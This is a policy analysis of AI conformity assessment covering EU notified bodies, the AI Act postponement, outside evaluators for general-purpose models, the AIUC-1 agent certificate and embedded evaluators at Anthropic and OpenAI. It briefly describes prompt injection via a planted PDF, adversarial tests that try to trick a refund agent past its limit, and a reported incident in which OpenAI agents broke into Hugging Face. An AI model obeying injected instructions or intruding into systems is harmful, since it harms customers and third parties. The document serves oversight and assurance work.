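The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how a notified body assesses a biometric system. The body examines the developer's quality management system (its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI) and the biometric system's technical documentation.

Suppose the developer of the stadium software reports that it wrongly matches one face in 10,000. The notified body reviews how the developer got this figure and, if necessary, can have full access to the training and test data. If it finds that the test photographs show few dark-skinned people, it can ask for more evidence or another test. If the developer's tests still do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, which an auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 is not required to do.

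The notified body can see the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, shown that they are insufficient, and given reasons for its request. This protects trade secrets, but it could hinder an assessor who suspects a fault that the documents do not reveal.

If the system passes, the developer gets a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If it fails because of its training data, the developer has to retrain it before applying again.

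The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew a certificate after reassessing the system. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the developer corrects the problem in time. Developers can appeal the notified body's decisions.

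During those years the notified body periodically audits the quality management system. It may visit the places where the developer designs and tests its AI, and may retest certified systems. Annex VII does not set how often the notified body must do these audits, whereas certifiers of management systems must return at least once a calendar year.

The Act does more than ISO/IEC 42001 to keep a certificate tied to the product. A developer must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. The Act is more lenient with systems that keep learning after sale, since changes the developer described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Reviewing changes also takes assessors' time, so a notified body's workload depends on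 how often developers alter their systems as well as on how many new systems they submit.

### Few assessors were ready by the original deadline

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. On March 18, less than five months earlier, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first organisation accredited to certify biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. If DEKRA is right, developers of biometric software could not have found an assessor with this accreditation before March.

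DEKRA described itself as authorised to conduct conformity assessments, but accreditation alone does not authorise an organisation to do so. A notifying authority must still designate the organisation and notify it to the Commission. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that only notified bodies may perform these assessments under the Act. Accreditation shortens the last stage, the period for objections, from two months to two weeks.

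Part of the delay came from governments. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2, 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, an overview of these appointments, found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that notified bodies for medical devices had warned of obstacles to their own designation. Some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. Until a country can process applications, an organisation cannot become a notified body there, even if it has excellent AI engineers.

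### What happened with medical devices

Certification can be slow when a large industry depends on a limited number of notified bodies, as it does for medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires outside assessment of many devices, and manufacturers often wait more than a year for a certificate.

In the European Commission's latest survey of notified bodies, 71% reported that a product certificate takes more than 13 months, according to a software vendor's press release, *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026). The vendor counts 51 active notified bodies and an estimated 15,000 or more pending applications, an average of about 300 per body.

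A shortage of reviewers seems to explain only part of the wait. Conformo.ai estimates that reviewing the technical documentation takes six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time, and that most of the remaining months pass while the notified body sends questions, the manufacturer prepares its answers, and the file goes back into the queue. The company sells software that finds gaps in applications early, so it benefits from blaming incomplete files. Still, ten weeks is less than a fifth of a 13-month wait. More reviewers would reduce the time files spend in the queue, but not the time manufacturers take to answer.

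AI assessments could suffer more from the same problem, at least at first. A device manufacturer can look up how earlier applicants proved that an implant was sterile, but an AI developer has no finished standard to follow when it has to prove that its training data are good enough. The developer is therefore more likely to send the wrong evidence and get another round of questions.

The queues for device and AI assessments also overlap, because a manufacturer of AI software that detects tumours in scans will usually need one notified body to assess both the device and its AI. The AI work will therefore fall on organisations that already have a backlog. From February 2027 they will also face binding time limits for device assessments and a cap on how often they can pause those limits to wait for answers. From 2028 they will have to publish their median time from application to certificate.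 These rules should make delays easier to see, but they may also encourage notified bodies to turn away difficult applications, which are likely to include those for AI devices.

### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The regulation, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved both deadlines for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
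| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and biometrics | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The regulation did not postpone the rules on how member states designate notified bodies, so organisations can use the extra time to qualify. It also simplified designation for organisations that already assess regulated products. If a product law allows it, an organisation can seek designation under both that law and the AI Act with one application and one assessment. An organisation designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act and can reuse its existing documents and certificates.

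A less noticeable change may help more where governments are behind schedule. For these combined applications, the authority that already handles a product law also acts under the AI Act, unless the member state chooses another. A medical-device notified body therefore does not have to wait for its government to set up a new authority. Organisations that want to assess biometric systems gain little, because biometrics come under Annex III and no older product law covers them.

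The regulation also put a deadline on a right that the Act had given, without a time limit, to notified bodies for regulated products. These bodies can assess the AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act, if the authority for their product law has checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must now apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the right lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. The amended article gives only the date for applying and leaves open whether a body that applies on time can keep assessing while it waits. Unless authorities allow this, the right will now mostly serve manufacturers who want an assessment before the rules apply.

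Several other changes reduce the number of systems that need a notified body. The regulation removed machinery from the products to which the Act's assessment rules apply directly, and the Commission will instead write AI requirements into machinery law. AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates work no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. AI is also no longer high-risk if the product containing it needs outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference.

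Notified bodies may have fewer AI products to assess, but one change may give them more work on each. For AI in regulated products, the original text applied only the parts of Annex VII on documentation, data, tests and access to the model. The new text also requires an assessment of the developer's quality management system and the periodic audits that follow.

The postponement also permanently exempts some systems. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply to a system already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date exempts further units of the same type and model. If the stadium software first goes on sale in November 2027, the developer can keep selling that version for years without a certificate. Under the original date, it would have needed an assessment before its first sale. Systems meant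 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Late standards, late authorities or too few assessors

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the new dates. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. A more general passage also mentions delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks. None of these passages gives the shortage of notified bodies itself as the reason.

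The structure of the Act supports that account. Developers of hiring, credit-scoring and exam-marking systems assess themselves, so they would not have been waiting for a notified body in August 2026, yet their deadline also moved by 16 months. They lacked a standard defining how accurate or well documented a system had to be, and more notified bodies would not have solved that problem.

For biometric systems the causes are harder to separate, because late standards increased the demand for assessors while delays by the authorities limited the supply. If a complete harmonised standard had been available, developers could have applied it and assessed their own systems, and the number of notified bodies would have mattered less. Without one, every developer of a new biometric system would have needed a notified body in August 2026, when, according to DEKRA, the first accreditation was a few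 months old.

If qualified organisations have applied and are waiting for an answer, governments could help by adding staff at the notifying authorities. If the authorities are ready but few organisations apply, the likelier causes are a lack of skilled people or too little expected income. DEKRA sought accreditation before the rules applied, which suggests that at least one large company expected to earn money from them. One company is weak evidence about the rest of the market, particularly for narrow technologies with few customers.

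Postponement could discourage such companies. In its announcement, DEKRA urged developers to get certified before the August 2026 deadline, and four months later the EU postponed it. An organisation that hires AI specialists early has to pay them while its customers wait. But keeping the date might have left developers of biometric systems queuing for one or two assessors, unable to sell. Postponing was probably the better choice for the self-assessed systems, since their developers had no finished standard to meet. For biometrics, the EU could have kept the date and let a public authority assess systems until enough notified bodies existed, as the Act already provides for police systems. That would have required staffed authorities, which some countries did not have.

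The regulation makes the Commission responsible for some assessments before sale. These are for systems that need a third-party assessment and that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Providers of these systems don't have to find a notified body, but the work passes to a public office that also has to supervise the models.

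### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk, must evaluate them and reduce the risks. Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter was published in July 2025 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signatories can use the code to show how they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

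The code's drafters disagreed with parts of the industry about outside evaluation. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft called for sufficient independent expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. One industry submission proposed that the code only encourage outside assessment, and only where a model added new risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The drafters discussed removing the requirement, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, but kept it in the final version. The non-profit Partnership on AI welcomed the requirement in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, saying that outside evaluators bring a wider range of expertise and make results easier to trust.

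The final code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exceptions described in an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer does not need an outside evaluator if it can show, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply. It is also exempt if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

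The exception for similar models saves evaluators' time. If a developer releases a slightly cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, a full second evaluation may reveal little. But models with equal benchmark scores can pose different risks. Two models might answer the same number of chemistry questions correctly, while one refuses dangerous requests and the other complies after a few attempts.

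The second exception depends on what counts as qualified and who decides. A public authority decides whether a notified body is qualified before any developer applies to it. No authority designates evaluators under the code, so the developer is the first to judge each candidate. Some rejections are legitimate, since a group that knows a great deal about biological weapons but cannot keep files secure should not test an unreleased model. But the developer could also reject a competent group because it expects a critical report.

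### A realistic exception or a reward for a weak search

Without an exception for developers who cannot find a suitable evaluator, a signatory might have to delay a model because every evaluator was busy. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and several large developers may want to hire them in the same month. A strict rule might also lead developers to hire an unqualified firm just to comply. The public would then get a reassuring report of little value, which could be worse than an open statement that no outsider had tested the model. Small developers would probably suffer most, because they can offer evaluators less money and prestige than the largest companies can.

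The counterargument is that a developer controls much of what determines whether its search for an evaluator succeeds. For example, a developer might contact three evaluators five weeks before release, offering each a week with the model, access only through the public interface, and a contract that lets the developer block publication. All three might decline. Another developer might start six months ahead, offer full access and a fair fee, and find that every qualified group is booked. Both could truthfully report that they could not appoint an evaluator, but only the second would have run into a shortage. Brundage and colleagues describe how evaluators already negotiate their access individually with developers, so unattractive terms are easy to offer and hard for outsiders to notice.

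The exception also prolongs the shortage that justified it. Evaluators can hire and train people if they expect steady work, but some of that work disappears if developers can meet the code without them.

Under the AI Act's rules for biometric systems, a developer that needs a notified body and cannot find one has to wait. Because the shortage delays its own product, the developer has a reason to plan early, book an assessor and press governments to designate more. Under the code, a developer that cannot find an evaluator can still release its model after testing it internally, and the public bears more of the risk. A long enough wait creates pressure to postpone the biometric rules, but that requires a public decision by the EU's legislators, while a developer can invoke the code's exception for a single model.

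The exception is defensible if somebody checks the developer's search for an evaluator. The check would require fairly simple records: when the developer began looking, whom it contacted, what access, time and money it offered, and why each candidate refused or was unsuitable. The AI Office gained powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, including the power to demand access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff. That is a small team to test every frontier model, but reading a developer's correspondence with a handful of evaluators takes far less work. The Office could also compare the correspondence with what the evaluators remember of the offer.

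## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents that requires testing every three months

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, which are systems that take actions through other software, such as paying a refund or changing a booking, instead of only answering questions. It requires most of its outside tests to be repeated every three months, whereas the European Union's AI Act sets no interval at which a notified body must retest a certified system. No law requires an agent's vendor to hold the certificate, but a corporate customer may ask for one before letting the agent handle its data.

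The certificate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance against losses caused by agents. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic.

### What the certificate covers

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the way a company manages AI. AIUC attached the July 15, 2026 release of AIUC-1 to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The release contains 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. For example, a vendor has to limit which data the agent can reach, log what it does, and have a plan for when the agent invents something that costs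 a customer money.

Few agents will have to meet all 51 requirements. Some apply only to agents with certain abilities, and the filing describes at least five as optional. These include an alert that sends high-risk outputs to a person for review, and a way for people to step in while the agent is working. Two vendors can therefore hold the same certificate even if only one has human reviewers.

The two society requirements cover cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical weapons. The vendor must "implement or document" guardrails, but neither requires an outside test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that vendors can meet some safety and society requirements with documents alone. His warning applies more to society than to safety, because the safety requirements include three kinds of outside test.

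The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, the customer-service agent made by the software company Intercom. To renew it, the vendor needs a new audit. Between audits, the certified agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter and publishes a history of the changes. In the first quarter of 2026, for instance, it merged a requirement to share transparency reports into a broader one on transparency. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new kinds of attack much faster than an international standards body could. But AIUC will probably revise the standard three or four times during the life of each certificate, so a buyer needs to know which version an agent met.

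### Which tests must come from outside

Six requirements in the July 2026 release have "third-party testing" in their titles:

| Requirement | What the tester examines | Longest interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B001 | Resistance to hostile inputs, including prompt injection | None stated |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as offensive content, bias, deception and high-risk advice | 3 months |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's purpose, such as political discussion from a shopping assistant | 3 months |
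| C012 | Other high-risk outputs listed in the agent's risk taxonomy | 3 months |
| D002 | Hallucinations, meaning false statements that the agent presents as fact | 3 months |
| D004 | Tool calls, meaning the actions the agent takes through other software | 3 months |

B001 covers prompt injection, which may be the most serious weakness of agents. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Fieldguide, a certified vendor of software for audit firms, gives the example of a malicious instruction inside a PDF that a client uploads. B001 calls for a programme of adversarial testing but does not say how often, so a buyer could not insist on quarterly tests based on the text alone. In practice, AIUC may run these tests along with the others, since the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public register of security certificates, says that certification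 involves quarterly adversarial testing.

The other five require an expert third party to "evaluate" the agent, but their wording does not give a pass mark. An agent that invented an answer in 1 of 100 tests and one that did so in 10 of 100 would both have been evaluated. Whether both would get the certificate depends on the criteria AIUC applies to the results.

A hypothetical agent in AIUC's filing, which might pay an unauthorised refund, shows how the tests differ from the audit. The auditor looks for evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have a limit, and that the vendor records each action. The tester tries to make the agent break the rules. If the limit is $200, the tester might pose as an angry customer and demand $2,000, or claim to be a manager who can lift the limit. Having a person approve sensitive payments is a supplemental control, which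 the vendor may leave out.

Three months is a short interval for certification, but many vendors change their agents more often. Suppose a vendor passes its tests on April 21 and switches the agent to a different language model on April 22. The vendor has to test significant changes itself before release, but the next outside test is not due until July 21. In its advice to financial regulators, AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after any material change, such as a new model or new system instructions, but its own standard requires third-party tests at fixed intervals.

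### One agent from scoping to retest

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for other businesses to deploy, has published more about its tests than most certified vendors. Its certificate dates from January 21, 2026. Two firms that audit against AIUC-1, Schellman and Sensiba (in *AIUC-1 Certification Services*), describe the process a vendor goes through, and AIUC's filing confirms who does the main parts.

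| Step | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Scoping: choosing the agent and its tools | The vendor, with AIUC or the auditor |
| Gap review: finding and fixing what is missing | AIUC in Schellman's account, the auditor in Sensiba's |
| Adversarial testing | AIUC |
| Audit of policies, settings and records | An auditor that the vendor chooses |
| Decision and certificate | AIUC |
| Retests at least every three months | AIUC |

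The vendor has considerable freedom in setting the scope of the assessment. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also influences which tools and data flows the assessment includes. This matters for companies like ElevenLabs, whose customers write their own instructions for the agents and connect them to their own systems. A bank could give a certified voice agent access to account records that the tests did not cover, and nobody outside the bank would have assessed the agent it deployed. AIUC accepts this point, and told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has set up its own use of the agent properly.

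The gap review shows the vendor which requirements it does not yet meet. Schellman writes that AIUC's team then works with the vendor to fix the gaps, for example by updating policies and changing the technical set-up. Sensiba says it does similar work with the vendor during evidence collection.

AIUC next tests the agent. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. If AIUC divided them evenly, each category had about 417 tests. Even an agent that passed all 417 could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%, or one in 140, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the attacks the agent will face, which is hard to ensure because attackers invent new ones. The rate applies to attacks, not to ordinary calls, so the agent could still work well for nearly every caller, but a determined attacker can try thousands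 of times.

The auditor examines the vendor's operational, legal and technical evidence. Sensiba says this includes production code, configuration and logs. The audit examines the product more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman puts the whole process at four to eight weeks, and Fin at four to ten.

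The certificate made ElevenLabs eligible for insurance on the agents its customers deploy. If the three-month limit runs from the date of the certificate, AIUC had to retest the agents by April 21 and July 21, 2026, and must do so again by October 21. The certificate expires in January 2027 unless ElevenLabs passes a new audit. ElevenLabs also contributes to the standard, so it has had some influence on the rules it must meet.

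### Who may audit, and who approves the auditors

AIUC had already certified several agents when Schellman (2026) announced on February 3 that it had become the first authorised auditor. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, received provisional accreditation in May 2026, and the accounting firm Sensiba followed in September. Sensiba's announcement lists BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other members of the group. BSI is not on that list, but it advertises an "Operational Controls Audit" for the certificate in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Counting BSI, the pool of auditors grew from one firm to seven in about eight months.

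Sensiba says its accreditation is provisional because a witness audit is under way, and that it will be fully accredited once it completes the audit to AIUC-1 standards. In a witness audit, an observer watches a firm assess a real client. This is a sensible check of competence because it reveals more than written answers about auditing. But a firm needs a paying client before it can qualify fully, and that first client gets an auditor whose competence is still being checked. A buyer who sees "accredited auditor" on a vendor's website should check the auditor's status on the date of the audit.

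AIUC itself accredits the auditors, according to Zeltser, and its filing refers to them as "AIUC-1-accredited". ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an online reference page, gets this wrong when it calls Schellman the "first ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". ANAB is the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditation body.

The mistake probably arose because ANAB did accredit Schellman to certify companies against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba's announcement distinguishes its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation, which ANAB granted in May 2025, from its provisional status for AIUC-1, which it gained more than a year later. An ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation is weak evidence that a firm can read an agent's code and logs and recognise a dangerous setting.

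The difference also affects who can correct a careless accreditor. Accreditation bodies in other countries review ANAB, but no outside body is responsible for checking whether AIUC approves unfit auditors. AIUC also has a commercial reason to want more auditors, because it cannot sell many certificates without them, though that does not mean it has approved any unfit firm.

Adding auditors also does little to increase the amount of testing, because AIUC runs the technical tests whichever auditor the vendor picks. AIUC must run roughly four rounds of tests a year for each certificate. If the number of certified agents rises quickly, a queue is more likely to form at AIUC than at the auditors.

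### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the scheme's most consequential weakness. He reports that another critic, Zack Korman, sees a conflict of interest at every step.

The argument is that AIUC earns more if more agents pass, because a certified vendor can buy insurance and return the next year, while a vendor that fails may give up. Since AIUC also writes the standard, it could make passing easier by dropping a requirement or making it optional. It could also add tests that only it carries out, which would increase demand for its services. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

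Vendors also choose their own auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser says that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged trust in SOC 2, a widely used report on how software companies protect data. He thinks the same pressure could affect how closely an AIUC-1 auditor examines the evidence.

Helping vendors fix gaps before the test creates a further conflict of interest for AIUC. ISO/IEC 42006 and the AI Act both try to prevent this kind of conflict by barring assessors from consultancy. If AIUC helps a vendor rewrite its safety settings and then tests the agent, a failure would reflect partly on AIUC's own advice. Because AIUC also knows what the tests contain, its advice could make the agent better at those tests without improving its resistance to other attacks as much. Assigning different staff to advising and testing would reduce the problem.

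Auditors differ on how much help they offer. Schellman says it acts as an independent assessor, not as a consultant or adviser. Sensiba promises "clear guidance, practical recommendations, and a positive audit experience". ISO/IEC 42006 restricts such recommendations, so a firm that audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 may have to behave differently depending on the standard.

However, the structure has one advantage over SOC 2. A vendor can look for a lenient auditor but not a lenient tester, because AIUC does all the testing. Even if an auditor overlooked a missing control, the agent would still have to pass AIUC's tests. The notes to Zeno.FM's podcast episode *AIUC-1*, which featured an AIUC cofounder and a Schellman auditor, contain a similar argument that competition cannot lower the certificate's standard because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial tests or does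 not.

The strength of that argument depends on the pass mark and on the independence of whoever sets it. If there is only one tester, any blind spot in its methods also affects every certified agent. If AIUC's tests missed one kind of prompt injection, a bank that bought five certified agents from five vendors could have the same vulnerability in all five. AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It also disclosed its commercial interest in outside assessments and asked regulators not to prescribe any particular certificate.

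Outsiders have some influence on the standard. Sensiba says that MITRE (a non-profit research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory helped to develop it, and that a consortium of more than 250 security leaders backs it. Many of those leaders work for companies that buy agents, so they have reason to want strict tests. They can advise on the requirements, but AIUC decides on each certificate.

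### Whether insurance makes AIUC stricter

AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because a certified agent that causes losses would cost AIUC money. The notes for *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, describe this as the tester having "skin in the game". In the episode, the founders present standards, audits and insurance as parts of one system for building confidence in agents.

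The idea has some merit because an insurer pays when a covered loss occurs, while an ordinary auditor gets its fee whether or not the agent later fails and usually suffers only if someone sues or the failure becomes a scandal. An insurer also receives claims, which show how agents fail in real use, and can turn those failures into new tests. No other certifier of AI agents has an obvious source of such information.

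But the argument depends on AIUC bearing the losses, and other companies appear to bear at least some of them. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, says that traditional insurers back the policy. The podcast notes mention insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market in which insurers share risks. Neither source states what share of a claim AIUC would pay.

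The share of claims that AIUC pays itself strongly affects its incentive to turn away weak agents. Suppose AIUC would earn $70,000 in fees and commission from certifying a weak agent that will probably cause $300,000 in insured losses. If outside insurers pay every claim, AIUC keeps the full $70,000. If AIUC pays 10% of the claims, it still comes out $40,000 ahead. It loses money only if it pays more than about 23%. The insurers could refuse to work with AIUC after a few bad years, and fear of that should restrain it even if it pays no claims. But this pressure works slowly, and a young company that needs to show growth may give more weight to this year's sales.

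The incentive also applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and a vendor may hold the certificate without buying insurance, or buy it elsewhere. In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company to obtain a policy backed by the certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Ada, a maker of customer-service agents, had its certificate in July 2025, so for at least six months AIUC could not have lost money on such a policy for Ada's agent.

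Even for insured agents, the policy covers less than the standard does. TBPN Digest describes cover for data leaks and for financial losses from hallucinations. If a recruitment agent gives worse answers to applicants with foreign names, the standard treats that bias as a harmful output, but the insurer loses nothing unless the policy covers discrimination claims. The insurer's incentive is stronger when a failure quickly causes a provable financial loss than when the harm is spread over many people who may never find out.

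Unlike a certifier, an insurer can also respond to mediocre test results by charging a higher premium, limiting the payout or excluding certain losses, and still let the agent have its certificate. It needs accurate results for its own pricing, but it does not need to share them with the vendor's customers. So even if its insurance business leads AIUC to test honestly, a buyer may learn little from the public certificate about how well the agent did.

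The founders' argument therefore gives a reason to expect careful testing of insured agents for a few kinds of loss, but much less reason to expect that AIUC will refuse certificates. Readers could judge this better if they knew the share of each claim that AIUC pays, the proportion of certified agents it insures, and the number of claims on certified agents. A different arrangement would require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers rather than developers hire the assessors.

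### What the public can see about the quarterly tests

Since June 30, 2026, certified vendors have been able to list their AIUC-1 certificates on STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's public register. Vendors have to request the listing, so a company missing from the register may still hold a certificate. The alliance helped develop the standard, which makes it a less independent record-keeper than a regulator would be.

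The dates below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) and the corresponding pages for Intercom, ElevenLabs, UiPath and Fieldguide. UiPath makes software that automates office work.

| Vendor | Date on the register |
| --- | --- |
| Ada | July 22, 2025 |
| Intercom | January 11, 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | January 21, 2026 |
| UiPath | February 26, 2026 |
| Fieldguide | April 13, 2026 (date of listing) |

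All five dates are earlier than the alliance's announcement, so they are probably when the certificates were issued, not when the entries were made. If so, Ada, Intercom and ElevenLabs had their certificates before Schellman became the first authorised auditor. Schellman may have audited some of them while it was qualifying, as Sensiba is doing now. The entries do not name the auditor, so a buyer would have to ask who it was.

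None of the five entries gives the date of a quarterly test. If AIUC retested these vendors at least every three months from the dates in the table, it should have completed at least ten rounds of retests by early October 2026: three during Ada's first year, two each for Intercom, ElevenLabs and UiPath, and one for Fieldguide. AIUC may have done all of them on time, but there appears to be no public record that would confirm it, and no published list of late or missed tests or of suspended or withdrawn certificates.

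Ada's entry also shows that the register is a poor guide to whether a certificate is still valid. On August 27, 2026, the entry still gave July 22, 2025, as the date the certificate was "created or renewed". By then, a 12-month certificate from that date would have been expired for five weeks. Ada may have renewed on time without anyone updating the page, it may have been in the middle of a new audit, or the certificate may have lapsed. The page shows neither an expiry date nor a status, so a customer cannot tell which.

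The entries also do not identify which quarterly release each agent met. The entries for Ada and Intercom both list "AIUC-1 v1.0", although they are dated almost six months apart and AIUC revises the text every quarter. The entry for ElevenLabs has no version number.

It is also unclear to outsiders what happens to an agent that fails a retest. Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask the vendor for evidence from the latest quarterly test. That is good advice for a large company with a security team and a contract to negotiate, but a small business that sees the certification mark on a website has less power to get an answer, and a person who talks to the agent has no power to get one.

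AIUC could settle most of these questions by publishing a short record for each certificate:

- the agent, its version, and the tools and data covered
- the release of the standard and the name of the auditor
- the date of issue and the date of expiry
- the date of each quarterly test, and whether the agent met the pass mark
- the current status: valid, suspended, withdrawn or expired

Vendors could reasonably object to publishing full test results, because a description of a successful attack would help the next attacker. Publishing only dates and a status would avoid this problem. In a similar proposal to financial regulators, AIUC suggested that an assessment record identify the configuration tested, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, and whether the system is approved, restricted or suspended. The proposal concerned records that banks keep about their own AI,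 but the same list would work for AIUC's certificates.

Figures for the whole scheme would also help, especially how many agents were submitted, how many failed and how many were withdrawn. If every agent eventually passes, the scheme might be lenient, or AIUC might be good at getting vendors to fix their agents first. The proportion of agents that fail their first retest would help to separate these explanations, because a retest shows whether the improvements lasted after certification.

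## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AIUC works from outside the companies whose agents it tests. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the companies and examine models that are still in training or that only staff use. These embedded evaluators have continuing access to a developer's internal systems and to at least some of its employees. Each company chooses its evaluators and negotiates the terms with them privately.

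### Short tests on the developer's terms

Before these agreements, evaluators mostly tested models briefly, ahead of release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented such tests as a way to check the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. But OpenAI controlled what the evaluators could publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

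An evaluator might also be unable to check the version that the developer released. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after a problem emerged, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external testing campaign had confirmed the fix, so the public had to rely on the company's account.

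Staying longer gave outside evaluators fuller records during an investigation in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, but they stayed for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

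### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on September 12 that his company would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI added a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

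Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding", contains four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the evaluation measure as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The difference matters because an auditor might never test a model. The Indian Express reports that the accord does not set out how the reviews should work.

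The companies then had to turn the pledges into contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, whose article The Indian Express carried, that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

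Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Another person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

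### The terms of the seven agreements

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR had started work inside the company, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI named four assessors on November 16:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers
- METR
- Transluce, a research organisation
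- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models

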